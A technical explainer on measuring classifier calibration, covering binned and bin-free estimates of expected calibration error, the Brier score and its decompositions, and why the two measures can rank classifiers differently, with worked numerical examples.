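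An analyst can make manipulation harder by fixing the bins before seeing any results or by reporting the ECE for several numbers of bins, but neither method removes the bias.

### Estimates that correct or choose the bins

No estimate of calibration error can work for every possible classifier. For example, two classifiers might both give scores close to 0.5, with no two cases sharing a score. For the first, every outcome is a coin flip, so the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. For the second, each exact score always leads to the same outcome, but the scores that lead to a positive follow no pattern, so the average squared gap between the score and the true probability is about 0.25. Samples from the two look the same, so any estimate of this gap must be wrong by at least about 0.125 for one of them, no matter how large the sample. Chatterjee and Barber state the general theorem.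 Every method therefore has to assume some regularity, usually that the calibration gap changes gradually with the score.

The debiased estimate keeps the bins and subtracts the expected effect of noise. For squared gaps, this effect is about p(1−p)/n_b in a bin with n_b cases, and the analyst can estimate it from the observed frequency. The correction takes little computation and works well when the bins suit the data. It cannot detect gaps that cancel inside a bin, and the debiased estimate can be negative for a well-calibrated classifier.

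Roelofs and colleagues introduced the monotone sweep, which chooses the number of equal-mass bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time for as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next, then computes the ECE with the last number that met this condition. The method assumes that a higher score should not mean a lower chance of a positive, so a fall is probably noise. In Roelofs and colleagues' test, the average size of the bias was about 30% smaller than for the debiased estimate. However, the curves in that test all rose with confidence, so the test did not cover cases where the assumption is false. The debiased estimate had less bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers.

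Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation instead. They prove that calculating binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test outcomes that rises at 45 degrees within each bin and can jump at the bin edges. Using too many bins therefore overfits the data. The analyst can fit curves with different numbers of bins on one part of the test set and keep the number whose curve best predicts the outcomes in the rest.

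Isotonic regression can choose the bins as well as recalibrate the scores, and Dimitriadis and colleagues use it this way in a procedure called CORP. Each distinct score starts as its own bin. If a bin has a lower observed frequency than the one below it, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the scores rise. In one set of 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, the algorithm merged all forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 into a bin where it rained 12.5% of the time, and all those from 21/52 to 42/52 into a bin where it rained 48.1% of the time. The analyst has nothing to choose, and forecasts with the same score always share a bin.

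The drawback is again that CORP assumes frequencies never fall as scores rise. Its estimates also improve slowly when every case has its own score. The error in the estimated frequencies then shrinks with the cube root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many cases. With only a few distinct scores, the error shrinks with the square root of n, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as many cases.

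### Estimates without bins

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measure calibration error without bins. They sort the cases from the lowest score to the highest, subtract each score from its outcome, and plot the running total of these differences divided by n. For a calibrated classifier, the line stays close to 0. It rises where the scores are too low and falls where they are too high. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov form of calibration error is the line's largest distance from 0. The Kuiper form is the distance between the line's highest and lowest points.

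In the smiling example, the line climbs to 4/100 = 0.04 over the forty images scored 0.10. It is still at 0.04 after the twenty scored 0.50, and it returns to 0 over the forty scored 0.90. Both forms therefore equal 0.04 when we read the line at the end of each group of tied scores.

Chance also moves the running total, but the standard deviation of this noise is at most 1/(2√n), so it shrinks toward zero as the test set grows. It is also easy to test whether a deviation is larger than chance would explain. For the ImageNet class "night snake", the largest deviation was 0.081, or 6.6 standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large less than once in ten billion times.

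The cumulative forms measure something different from ECE because errors of opposite sign cancel in the running total. This is why the smiling example has a cumulative value of 0.04 but an ECE of 0.08. In Chatterjee and Barber's example with 25 cycles, the running total never gets further from 0 than 0.2 × 1/50 = 0.004, although every score is wrong by 0.2. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that the cumulative forms can detect any fixed miscalibration given enough data, but their size is a poor guide to the average gap.

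Smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, replaces the hard edges of bins with a bell curve. At each point between 0 and 1, it adds up the differences between outcomes and scores, giving the most weight to cases scored near that point. It then takes the absolute value and averages over the range. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method searches for the curve width that equals the resulting smoothed ECE, so the user has nothing to adjust. The method also reflects the curve at 0 and 1, which prevents distortion at the ends of the range.

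Smoothing removes the sudden jumps that exact ECE can make. For the classifier that gives 0.51 to every smiling face and 0.49 to every other face, smoothed ECE is about 0.06, while exact ECE is 0.49. Exact ECE is the average gap between scores and frequencies, so smoothed ECE greatly understates that gap here.

Smoothing also has practical limits. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports cutting the test data to 5,000 cases for the smoothed plots because of memory limits. These plots also made it harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression, because they do not show how informative the probabilities are. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the logits instead, by adding random noise. The estimate converges on a well-defined value as the test set grows, but the analyst has to choose the amount of noise, much like choosing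 a bin width.

### V-ECE

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, remove the upward bias by measuring the gaps on cases they did not use to find those gaps. They split the test set into five parts and train a recalibration method on four. For each case in the fifth, they use the method to estimate whether the original score is too low or too high. If it is too low, they record the outcome minus the score, and if too high, the score minus the outcome. They repeat this for each part and average the results.

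On average, a case adds the size of the gap if the recalibration method gets the direction right and subtracts it otherwise. The expected result therefore can't exceed the true ECE, apart from a small effect of replacing negative totals with 0. The method's task is fairly easy because it needs only the direction of each correction, not its size. The direction is usually clear where the gap is large, and a mistake has little effect on the result where the gap is small. Separate totals for overconfident and underconfident scores also show which way the classifier errs.

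To test the estimate, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers with a known calibration error. They took 176 two-class classifiers, eight for each of 22 datasets, and fitted a flexible model to the relation between their scores and the real outcomes. They then treated the fitted relation as the truth and drew new outcomes from it three times. These are the results for ECE with absolute gaps:

| Estimate | Median ratio to true ECE | Share of estimates above true ECE | Rank correlation with true order |
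|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.40 | 93% | 0.79 |
| Smoothed ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 0.78 |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |

V-ECE came closest to the true value in this table, and the estimates that use the same outcomes to find and measure the gaps were mostly too high. But plain equal-width bins ranked the eight classifiers for each dataset better than equal-mass bins or V-ECE did. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the classifiers does not change their order. The advice from 2019 to 2022 to prefer equal-mass bins therefore holds better for estimating the size of the error than for ranking two-class models. Many of these classifiers were nearly calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the ranking result may not carry over to classifiers that are less well calibrated.

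With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimates and, on most measures, the best at ranking. Its estimate was typically about 70% of the true error, whereas the one earlier method in the comparison, which smooths over the whole list of probabilities, typically gave more than twice the true error. Because V-ECE trains forty small models, it takes about 1.6 seconds per thousand cases on a laptop, compared with well under a millisecond for binning.

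### The ranking-based estimate

Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which sorts the cases by score and subtracts each score from its outcome. It then multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, adds up the products and divides by n. Neighbours have almost the same score, so they should have almost the same calibration gap, g. Their chance errors are independent and cancel on average in the product, which leaves g², so rankECE estimates the average squared gap. Binning multiplies the noise by itself, and because that square is always positive, it doesn't cancel.

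The expected value of rankECE is never above the true average squared gap, and it falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls across the range of scores. In the example with 25 cycles, V is at most 20, so with 10,000 cases the expected value is at most 0.0021 below the true value of 0.04. Ten equal bins would give only 0.0016 for the same classifier, even with unlimited data.

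In simulations with smooth, spiky and rapidly oscillating patterns, rankECE came closer to the true value than binned estimates that used either ten bins or bin counts that grew with the sample size. Chatterjee and Barber then tested four language models that label Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. On the Amazon reviews, ten bins gave good estimates for two of the models but inconsistent ones for the other two, and one bin for every twenty cases gave estimates that stayed too high. RankECE was close to the reference value for all four. That reference value was a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, so it would miss any calibration gaps that averaged out within its bins.

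Comparing single neighbours gives a noisier estimate. For a calibrated classifier with scores near 0.9 and 1,000 test cases, rankECE has a standard error of 0.09/√1,000 ≈ 0.0028, which is as large as the square of a 0.05 gap. A debiased estimate with fifteen equal-mass bins has a standard error of only about 0.0005, because each bin pools many cases before squaring. The binned estimate is therefore more precise on a small test set if the gap changes slowly with the score. RankECE is more useful when the test set is large or the gap might change sign within a bin. It also requires cases that can be sorted by a single score, so it can check the probability of one class or the confidence in the predicted class, but not a whole list of class probabilities.

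## What does the Brier score measure?

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With p for the stated probability of a positive and y for the outcome (1 or 0), the score on n test cases is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. When a classifier gives "smiling" a probability of 0.90, the score for that prediction is (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 if the person is smiling and 0.90² = 0.81 if not. A probability of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

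In the smiling example, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct answer for 64 of the 100 images. These are 32 smiling faces with 0.90 for "smiling" and 32 faces that aren't smiling with 0.10. It assigns the correct answer only 0.10 for another 16 images and 0.50 for the remaining 20. The Brier score is therefore (64 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.25)/100 = 0.186.

The Brier score has a separate term for each case, so it needs no bins, and tied scores cause no trouble. With two classes, it is also the same whether it is computed from the probability of the positive class or of the predicted class. For this classifier it is 0.186 either way, whereas the one-bin ECE was 0 or 0.08 depending on that choice.

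Unlike binned ECE, the Brier score is not biased upward, but it still varies by chance. On a hundred images like these, its standard error would be about 0.029. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated a forecaster who states the true probabilities, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.167. In 95% of test sets, the score fell between 0.144 and 0.190 with 300 cases per set and between 0.154 and 0.179 with 1,000.

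### Brier's original formula

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. The formula that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed covers any number of classes:

P = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j (f_ij − E_ij)².

Here f_ij is the probability that forecast i gives to class j, and E_ij is 1 if that class occurred and 0 otherwise. The hair-colour classifier gives 0.6 to black, 0.3 to brown and 0.1 to blond. If the hair is black, the forecast's score is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If it is blond, the score is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.9² = 1.26. The worst possible score is 2, which a forecast gets by giving a probability of 1 to a class that did not occur.

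With two classes, this formula counts every error twice. A forecast of 0.90 for rain is also a forecast of 0.10 for no rain, and both miss the outcome by the same amount. Brier's original score is therefore double the binary score in use today. On the original scale, the score for the hundred face images would be 0.372. Brier's example of ten rain forecasts has a score of 0.19, which is 0.095 in the modern form.

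Machine learning papers on problems with several classes generally define the Brier score as a sum over classes. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way, but also describes its estimate as an average over classes, although the formula beside that description only sums. With a thousand classes, averaging gives a score a thousand times smaller than summing, so comparing two published Brier scores requires knowing which version each one uses.

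### Why the true probability has the best expected score

Suppose a positive has true probability q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the outcome is 1 and the cost is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q the outcome is 0 and the cost is p². The expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the variance of the outcome, which doesn't depend on p. The first term is 0 when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

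Without the squaring, forecasters could improve their average score by exaggerating. Suppose the score were the plain distance between p and the outcome, with lower scores better, and the true chance of rain were 0.7. Stating 0.7 would give an average score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 1 would give 0.30. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that under this linear score, stating 0 or 1 always gives the best average unless the true probability is exactly one half. Brier remarked that forecasters can't beat his score with unjustified zeros and ones. In the rain example, stating 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

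Small forecast errors raise the expected Brier score very little. An error of 0.1 in either direction adds 0.01, whatever the true probability. A change in the true probability itself can have a much larger effect. Hoessly points out that if it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecaster states it correctly both times, the expected score rises by 0.07, from 0.09 to 0.16.

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

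The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole test set into two parts. Group the cases by stated probability, and let w_k be the share of cases with stated probability p_k and q_k their observed frequency of positives. The average cost in group k is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k), so

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k).

The first sum is the calibration loss, the average squared calibration gap. The second is the refinement loss, which would remain even if every stated probability equalled its observed frequency. It is small when the classifier sorts cases into groups that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative.

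The refinement loss splits again. Write ȳ for the base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation, which uses the identity

Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)².

Substituting it gives the three-term form that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is Murphy's name for the calibration loss, so a small value is good. Resolution, Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)², measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the base rate, so a large value is good. Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on the base rate.

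For the hundred images, with a base rate of 0.50:

| Stated probability | Share of images | Observed frequency q | Squared gap | q(1 − q) | (q − 0.50)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.008 | 0.178 | 0.072 |

The two-part split is 0.186 = 0.008 + 0.178, and Murphy's is 0.186 = 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25.

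Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive derivation that compares the scores of three forecasts. The original probabilities score 0.186. The recalibrated ones, which replace each probability with its observed frequency, score 0.178. A constant forecast of the base rate scores 0.25. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers the original score (0.186 − 0.178). Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecast scores than the base-rate forecast (0.25 − 0.178). Uncertainty is the base-rate forecast's score.

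Siegert's comparison also works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score has a reliability part and a resolution part. The Brier score is special because both parts are squared distances on the reliability diagram. Reliability uses each point's distance to the diagonal, and resolution uses its distance to a horizontal line at the base rate.

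Recalibration can remove only 0.008 of the 0.186. The remaining 0.178 is refinement loss, which comes from variation in the outcomes among images with the same stated probability. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides this loss into grouping loss, which arises when the classifier gives the same probability to cases that could be distinguished from the input, and noise that the input cannot explain. In the paper's example, half of the cases have a 90% chance of being positive and half have a 10% chance, but the classifier gives all of them 0.50. Its calibration loss is 0, its grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and the noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. A better classifier can reduce the grouping loss, but reducing the noise requires more informative inputs. If a careful viewer can nearly always see from a photograph whether someone is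 smiling, most of the 0.178 is grouping loss that a better classifier could avoid.

### Estimating the parts

The Brier score is simple to compute, but estimating its parts raises the same problems as binned ECE. If no two test cases share a stated probability, every q_k(1 − q_k) is 0, and the entire Brier score is counted as calibration loss.

Binning avoids this, but the three terms then add up to the Brier score of the bin means, not of the original forecasts. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the exact formula needs two more terms:

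Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2C.

V is the variance of the stated probabilities within bins, and C is their covariance with the outcomes within bins, both averaged over all cases. If all hundred face images go into one bin, reliability and resolution are both 0, so Murphy's three terms add up to 0.25. With V = 0.128 and C = 0.096, adding V and subtracting 2C gives 0.25 + 0.128 − 0.192 = 0.186.

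Stephenson and colleagues found the same discrepancy in 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than average. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the three terms added up to about 0.25. They suggest counting the extra terms as part of resolution, because adjusting the probabilities one for one cannot easily remove them.

Another solution, used by Siegert, is to calculate the calibration loss from differences between scores instead of bin means. The analyst recalibrates the original probabilities by any suitable method and takes the resulting improvement in the score as the calibration loss. A poor method can make the score worse, which would imply a negative calibration loss. For instance, replacing all hundred probabilities with the overall frequency of 0.50 raises the score from 0.186 to 0.25. In such cases, Siegert keeps the original forecasts and sets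 the calibration loss to 0.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses isotonic regression for the recalibration, which guarantees that the calibration loss and the resolution are never negative and that the parts add up exactly. The paper applies it to four sets of forecasts of whether a solar flare of at least a certain strength would occur the next day. The uncertainty was 0.211 for all four sets because they covered the same days.

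| Source of the forecasts | Brier score | Calibration loss | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

Most of the American forecasts' lead over the Korean ones comes from resolution, since the two have almost the same calibration loss. Recalibration could improve the Dublin forecasts the most, lowering their score to about 0.159.

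That figure is probably a little too low. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this kind of split overstates how good the score would be after recalibration, because it uses the same outcomes both to correct the forecasts and to score them. Chance variation raises the calibration loss and lowers the refinement loss by the same amount, about 0.0014 for a calibrated classifier with 1,000 cases, fifteen bins and probabilities near 0.9.

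### Interpreting a score of 0.186

If half of the people are smiling, a Brier score of 0.186 means that the classifier does better than a constant forecast of 0.50, which would score 0.25. The square root of the score, 0.43, is the typical distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are always 0 or 1. Neither number measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones.

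Even a perfect forecaster scores 0 only if every outcome is certain in advance. Hoessly argues that a score of 0 should make a clinical researcher suspect an error or overfitting, since few medical risks are exactly 0% or 100%. The warning applies less to tasks such as recognizing a smile, where the image may fully determine the answer.

The Brier score includes the refinement loss as well as the calibration loss, so the common claim that a lower score means better calibration is false. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gave 0.25 to half of the images and 0.75 to the other half would score 0.1875, slightly worse than the overconfident classifier's 0.186. The Belgian solar flare forecasts have a better Brier score than the Korean ones but twice the calibration loss.

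One of Hoessly's simulations separates calibration from refinement. The true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster overstated each by 0.1, and another was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the second was calibrated except near 0 and 1, because its errors in the two directions balanced out among cases with the same stated probability. Its random errors raised the refinement loss because cases with different true probabilities received the same stated probability.

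A low Brier score limits the calibration error. The calibration loss cannot exceed the Brier score, and ECE cannot exceed the square root of the calibration loss, so a Brier score of 0.01 guarantees an ECE of at most 0.10. This guarantee is nearly useless for rare events. If 1% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, it overstates the average risk fivefold, but its Brier score is only 0.04² + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0115.

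### The base rate and the Brier skill score

A constant forecast equal to the base rate ȳ is calibrated and has no resolution, so its Brier score is ȳ(1 − ȳ). This is 0.25 at a base rate of 0.50 but 0.0475 at a base rate of 0.05. A score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent on the face images, but for a disease that affects 5% of patients it is worse than the score from forecasting a 5% risk for every patient.

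Brier scores from different populations are therefore not comparable. Hoessly simulated outcomes from two models fitted to US health survey data, one for osteoporosis, which 7% of people had, and one for smoking, which 26% did. Osteoporosis forecasts that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, while smoking forecasts that matched the true probabilities scored worse, at 0.168.

The usual correction is the Brier skill score,

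skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (Brier score of a reference forecast).

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the reference, and negative for a worse one. The reference is usually the base rate, which gives the smiling classifier a skill of 1 − 0.186/0.25 = 0.256. In Murphy's terms, this is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, or (0.072 − 0.008)/0.25.

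The choice of reference can change the skill score considerably. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score for continuous quantities that is closely related to the Brier score. The forecasts averaged an error score of 0.138, compared with 0.22 for the long-term distribution of temperatures and 0.18 for a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Their skill is 0.37 against the first reference and 0.23 against the second. Siegert recommends the stronger reference because temperatures were rising, and anyone could have used that trend.

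Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that if the base rate comes from the test set itself, the skill score's denominator depends on the outcomes, and the score is no longer exactly proper. The problem shrinks as the test set grows, and taking the base rate from other data avoids it.

Dividing by the reference also does not make skill scores comparable across all populations, because the best achievable skill depends on how much the true probabilities vary. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts had a skill of about 0.33 when the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only about 0.13 for smoking. A low skill score can therefore mean either a poor model or a population whose members have similar risks. On small test sets, even a perfect forecast can have negative skill, as happened in 6% of the simulations with 300 cases and true probabilities between 0 and 0.2.

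### The Brier score as an average decision loss

The Brier score also has an interpretation in terms of decisions. If a false positive has a loss of t and a missed positive has a loss of 1 − t, scaled so that the two add up to 1, the best threshold for acting is t. The interpretation assumes that users have different losses, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that they all take the stated probability p at face value.

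- If the case is negative, every user with a threshold below p acts wrongly. Their losses add up to ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2.
- If the case is positive, every user with a threshold above p wrongly fails to act. Their losses add up to ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2.

Each result is half of the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average decision loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the costs so that the average equals the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the same equality but uses costs of t and 1 − t, so its equation is missing a factor of 2, which does not affect how classifiers rank.

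This reading shows where miscalibration does harm. In the smiling example, a user with a threshold of 0.15 should act on the forty images with a stated probability of 0.10, because 20% of them show a smile, but a user who trusts the stated probability does not act. A user with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 wrongly acts on images that are only 80% likely to show a smile. Recalibration would change no decision at thresholds outside the ranges 0.10 to 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.90. The extra losses in these two ranges, added up and doubled, equal the calibration loss of 0.008.

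A graph of the doubled loss against the threshold is called a Murphy curve, and the area under it is the Brier score. Its height at a threshold of one half is the share of cases that the classifier labels wrongly, which is 0.26 in the example. If one classifier's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, it scores better under every proper scoring rule. The American solar flare forecasts had a lower curve than the Korean ones at every threshold. When two curves cross, which classifier is better depends on how bad each kind of error is for the user.

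The main objection to the Brier score is that it spreads weight evenly over all thresholds. Assel and others argued in 2017 that this gives weight to thresholds no clinician would use. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might consider any threshold from 5% to 20% reasonable, but not one of 70%. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose averaging the loss only over the plausible range. On the face images, a user whose threshold certainly lies between 0.30 and 0.70 would lose nothing from the miscalibration. The full Brier score suits an evaluator who doesn't know the users' thresholds or expects them to vary widely.

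### The logarithmic score

The other widely used strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, which machine learning researchers call log loss or cross-entropy. For each forecast, it is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The forecasts for the hundred face images average 0.574, and recalibration would reduce this to 0.539.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score both average decision losses over thresholds, but the logarithmic score weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.50. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the general form, a weighted average of decision losses over thresholds, to estimate proper scores from queries that reveal only whether each probability reaches a given threshold.

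In practice, the Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for probabilities near 0 and 1. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a 10% chance and one forecaster says 0 while another says 0.25. The forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125, but its expected logarithmic loss is infinite because the event will sometimes happen. The Korean solar flare forecasts received an infinite logarithmic score for this reason and ranked behind the Dublin forecasts, which they had beaten on the Brier score.

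The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic score treats a mistaken probability of zero as "an unforgivable sin", as Dimitriadis and colleagues recount. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because it can be interpreted directly in bits of information. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while the platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is better if users will act on very small probabilities, where 0.001 and 0.00001 call for different decisions. The Brier score barely distinguishes the two, but a single badly wrong forecast can add at most 1/n to it.

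## How can the two measures rank the same classifiers in opposite orders?

ECE and the Brier score disagree when one classifier has the lower ECE and the other has the lower Brier score. This can happen in four ways:

- Better discrimination can make up for worse calibration in the Brier score but not in ECE.
- ECE averages the absolute calibration gaps, while the calibration loss in the Brier score averages their squares.
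- Binning and chance can put two ECE values in the wrong order.
- With several classes, researchers often compute ECE from one probability per case and the Brier score from all of them.

### Better discrimination can outweigh worse calibration

The less well calibrated of two classifiers has the better Brier score whenever its advantage in refinement loss is larger than its disadvantage in calibration loss. On the hundred face images, the classifier with scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 has an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.186. A constant forecast of 0.50 has a better ECE, at 0, but a worse Brier score, at 0.25. The classifier's calibration loss is 0.008 higher than the constant forecast's, but its refinement loss is 0.072 lower.

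The difference in ECE can be large. The classifier that gives 0.51 to every smiling face and 0.49 to every other face has an ECE of 0.49. Its Brier score is 0.49² = 0.2401, still slightly better than the constant forecast's.

Higher accuracy can cause the same reversal, even when a model's confidence says nothing about which answers are wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a language model that states the same confidence q for every answer and is right a fraction a of the time. Computed from confidence and correctness, its scores are

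ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q).

Suppose two models always state a confidence of 0.70. One is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. The other is right 90% of the time, which gives it a worse ECE of 0.20 but a better Brier score of 0.13. Its refinement loss, a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, is lower because it makes fewer mistakes. If both models had stated 0.95, the more accurate one would have done better on both measures. When two models always state the same confidence, and it is above one half, the measures can disagree only if the more accurate model is underconfident.

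A real comparison in *RCProb* (2026) shows a similar pattern. The interpretable model with the lowest ECE had a much worse Brier score and was right only 72% of the time.

### Squaring gives large gaps more weight

Expected calibration error and the Brier score can rank two classifiers in opposite orders even when the classifiers have identical discrimination. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.10 to 450 of 1,000 cases, 0.50 to 100 and 0.90 to the other 450. Version A adds 0.04 to every probability. Version B changes 0.50 to 0.80 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

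| Version | Stated probabilities | ECE | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14, 0.54, 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.106 | 0.1076 |
| B | 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.0090 | 0.106 | 0.1150 |

Version B has the lower ECE because 90% of its probabilities are exactly right. But the other 10% are off by 0.30, which adds 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.009 to the calibration loss, more than five times the total for version A.

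The average of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. Applied to the sizes of the calibration gaps, this gives

calibration loss = ECE² + variance of the gap sizes.

Version A has the same gap everywhere, so the variance is 0 and the calibration loss is 0.04² = 0.0016. For version B, the variance is 0.0081 and the calibration loss is 0.0009 + 0.0081 = 0.009. If two classifiers have the same refinement loss, the measures can therefore rank them in opposite orders only if the one with the lower ECE has more uneven gaps.

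Stating p when the observed frequency is q raises the expected Brier score by exactly (p − q)² compared with stating q. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, show that no proper scoring rule gives an increase of |p − q| instead. Suppose three equally common groups have positive rates of 10%, 10% and 70%, and a forecaster who cannot tell them apart must state one number for all of them. The true probability is then the overall frequency, 0.30, so 0.30 must have the best expected score under any proper scoring rule. But the average absolute distance to the three frequencies is 0.267 from 0.30 and only 0.20 from 0.10. A rule that penalized absolute gaps would therefore give 0.10 a better expected score than 0.30, so it would not be proper.

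ECE is still a valid description of the average gap, so someone who wants to know how far a typical stated probability is from the observed frequency may reasonably prefer version B. Reporting the calibration loss, or its square root, instead of ECE avoids this source of disagreement.

### Binning and chance can reorder close values

The number of bins can determine whether ECE and the Brier score rank two classifiers differently. A constant forecast of 0.55 has a Brier score of 0.2525, which is worse than the smiling classifier's, and an ECE of 0.05 for any number of bins. With three bins, the smiling classifier's ECE is 0.08, so the constant forecast ranks first on ECE but second on the Brier score. With one bin, the smiling classifier's gaps cancel and its ECE is 0, so it ranks first on both measures. The rankings match only because using one bin hides the classifier's miscalibration.

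Chance can also reverse the order. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives probabilities near 0.9, and a second version adds 0.01 to each. With 1,000 cases and fifteen equal-mass bins, noise makes their expected ECEs nearly equal. When both versions are tested on the same cases, the calibrated one has the higher ECE in about a third of test sets. With 10,000 cases, that share falls to about 7%.

The Brier score is unbiased, but the true scores of the two versions differ by only 0.01² = 0.0001, so it also ranks them in the wrong order in about 30% of test sets with 1,000 cases and 5% of those with 10,000. If each version were tested on its own sample of 1,000 cases, either measure would rank them correctly only slightly more often than chance. A disagreement between the measures about nearly equal classifiers is therefore weak evidence about either classifier, unless the test set is large and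 shared.

In tests by Berta and colleagues on problems with more than two classes, V-ECE ordered the classifiers best. Its rank correlation with the true order was still only about 0.8, which corresponds to roughly one pair of classifiers in five being in the wrong order.

### The two scores may use different probabilities

With several classes, the usual ECE compares confidence with accuracy, while the usual Brier score covers the whole list of probabilities. Suppose that 60 of 100 people have black hair, 10 have brown hair and 30 have blond hair. Two classifiers each give the same probabilities to every image:

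| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for black, brown and blond | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.09, 0.28 |
| Confidence ECE | 0 | 0.03 |
| Brier score of the confidence | 0.2400 | 0.2409 |
| Classwise ECE | 0.133 | 0.020 |
| Brier score of the whole list | 0.6200 | 0.5414 |

Both classifiers always predict black, and C's probability for black is exactly right, so C does better on both measures of confidence. But C's probability is 0.20 too high for brown and 0.20 too low for blond, so D does better on both measures that include every class. An evaluator who reports confidence ECE with the whole-list Brier score, a common combination, would see a reversal only because the first measure uses just the predicted class and the second uses every class. Averaging the Brier score over the classes instead of summing it would divide every score by three and leave the order unchanged.

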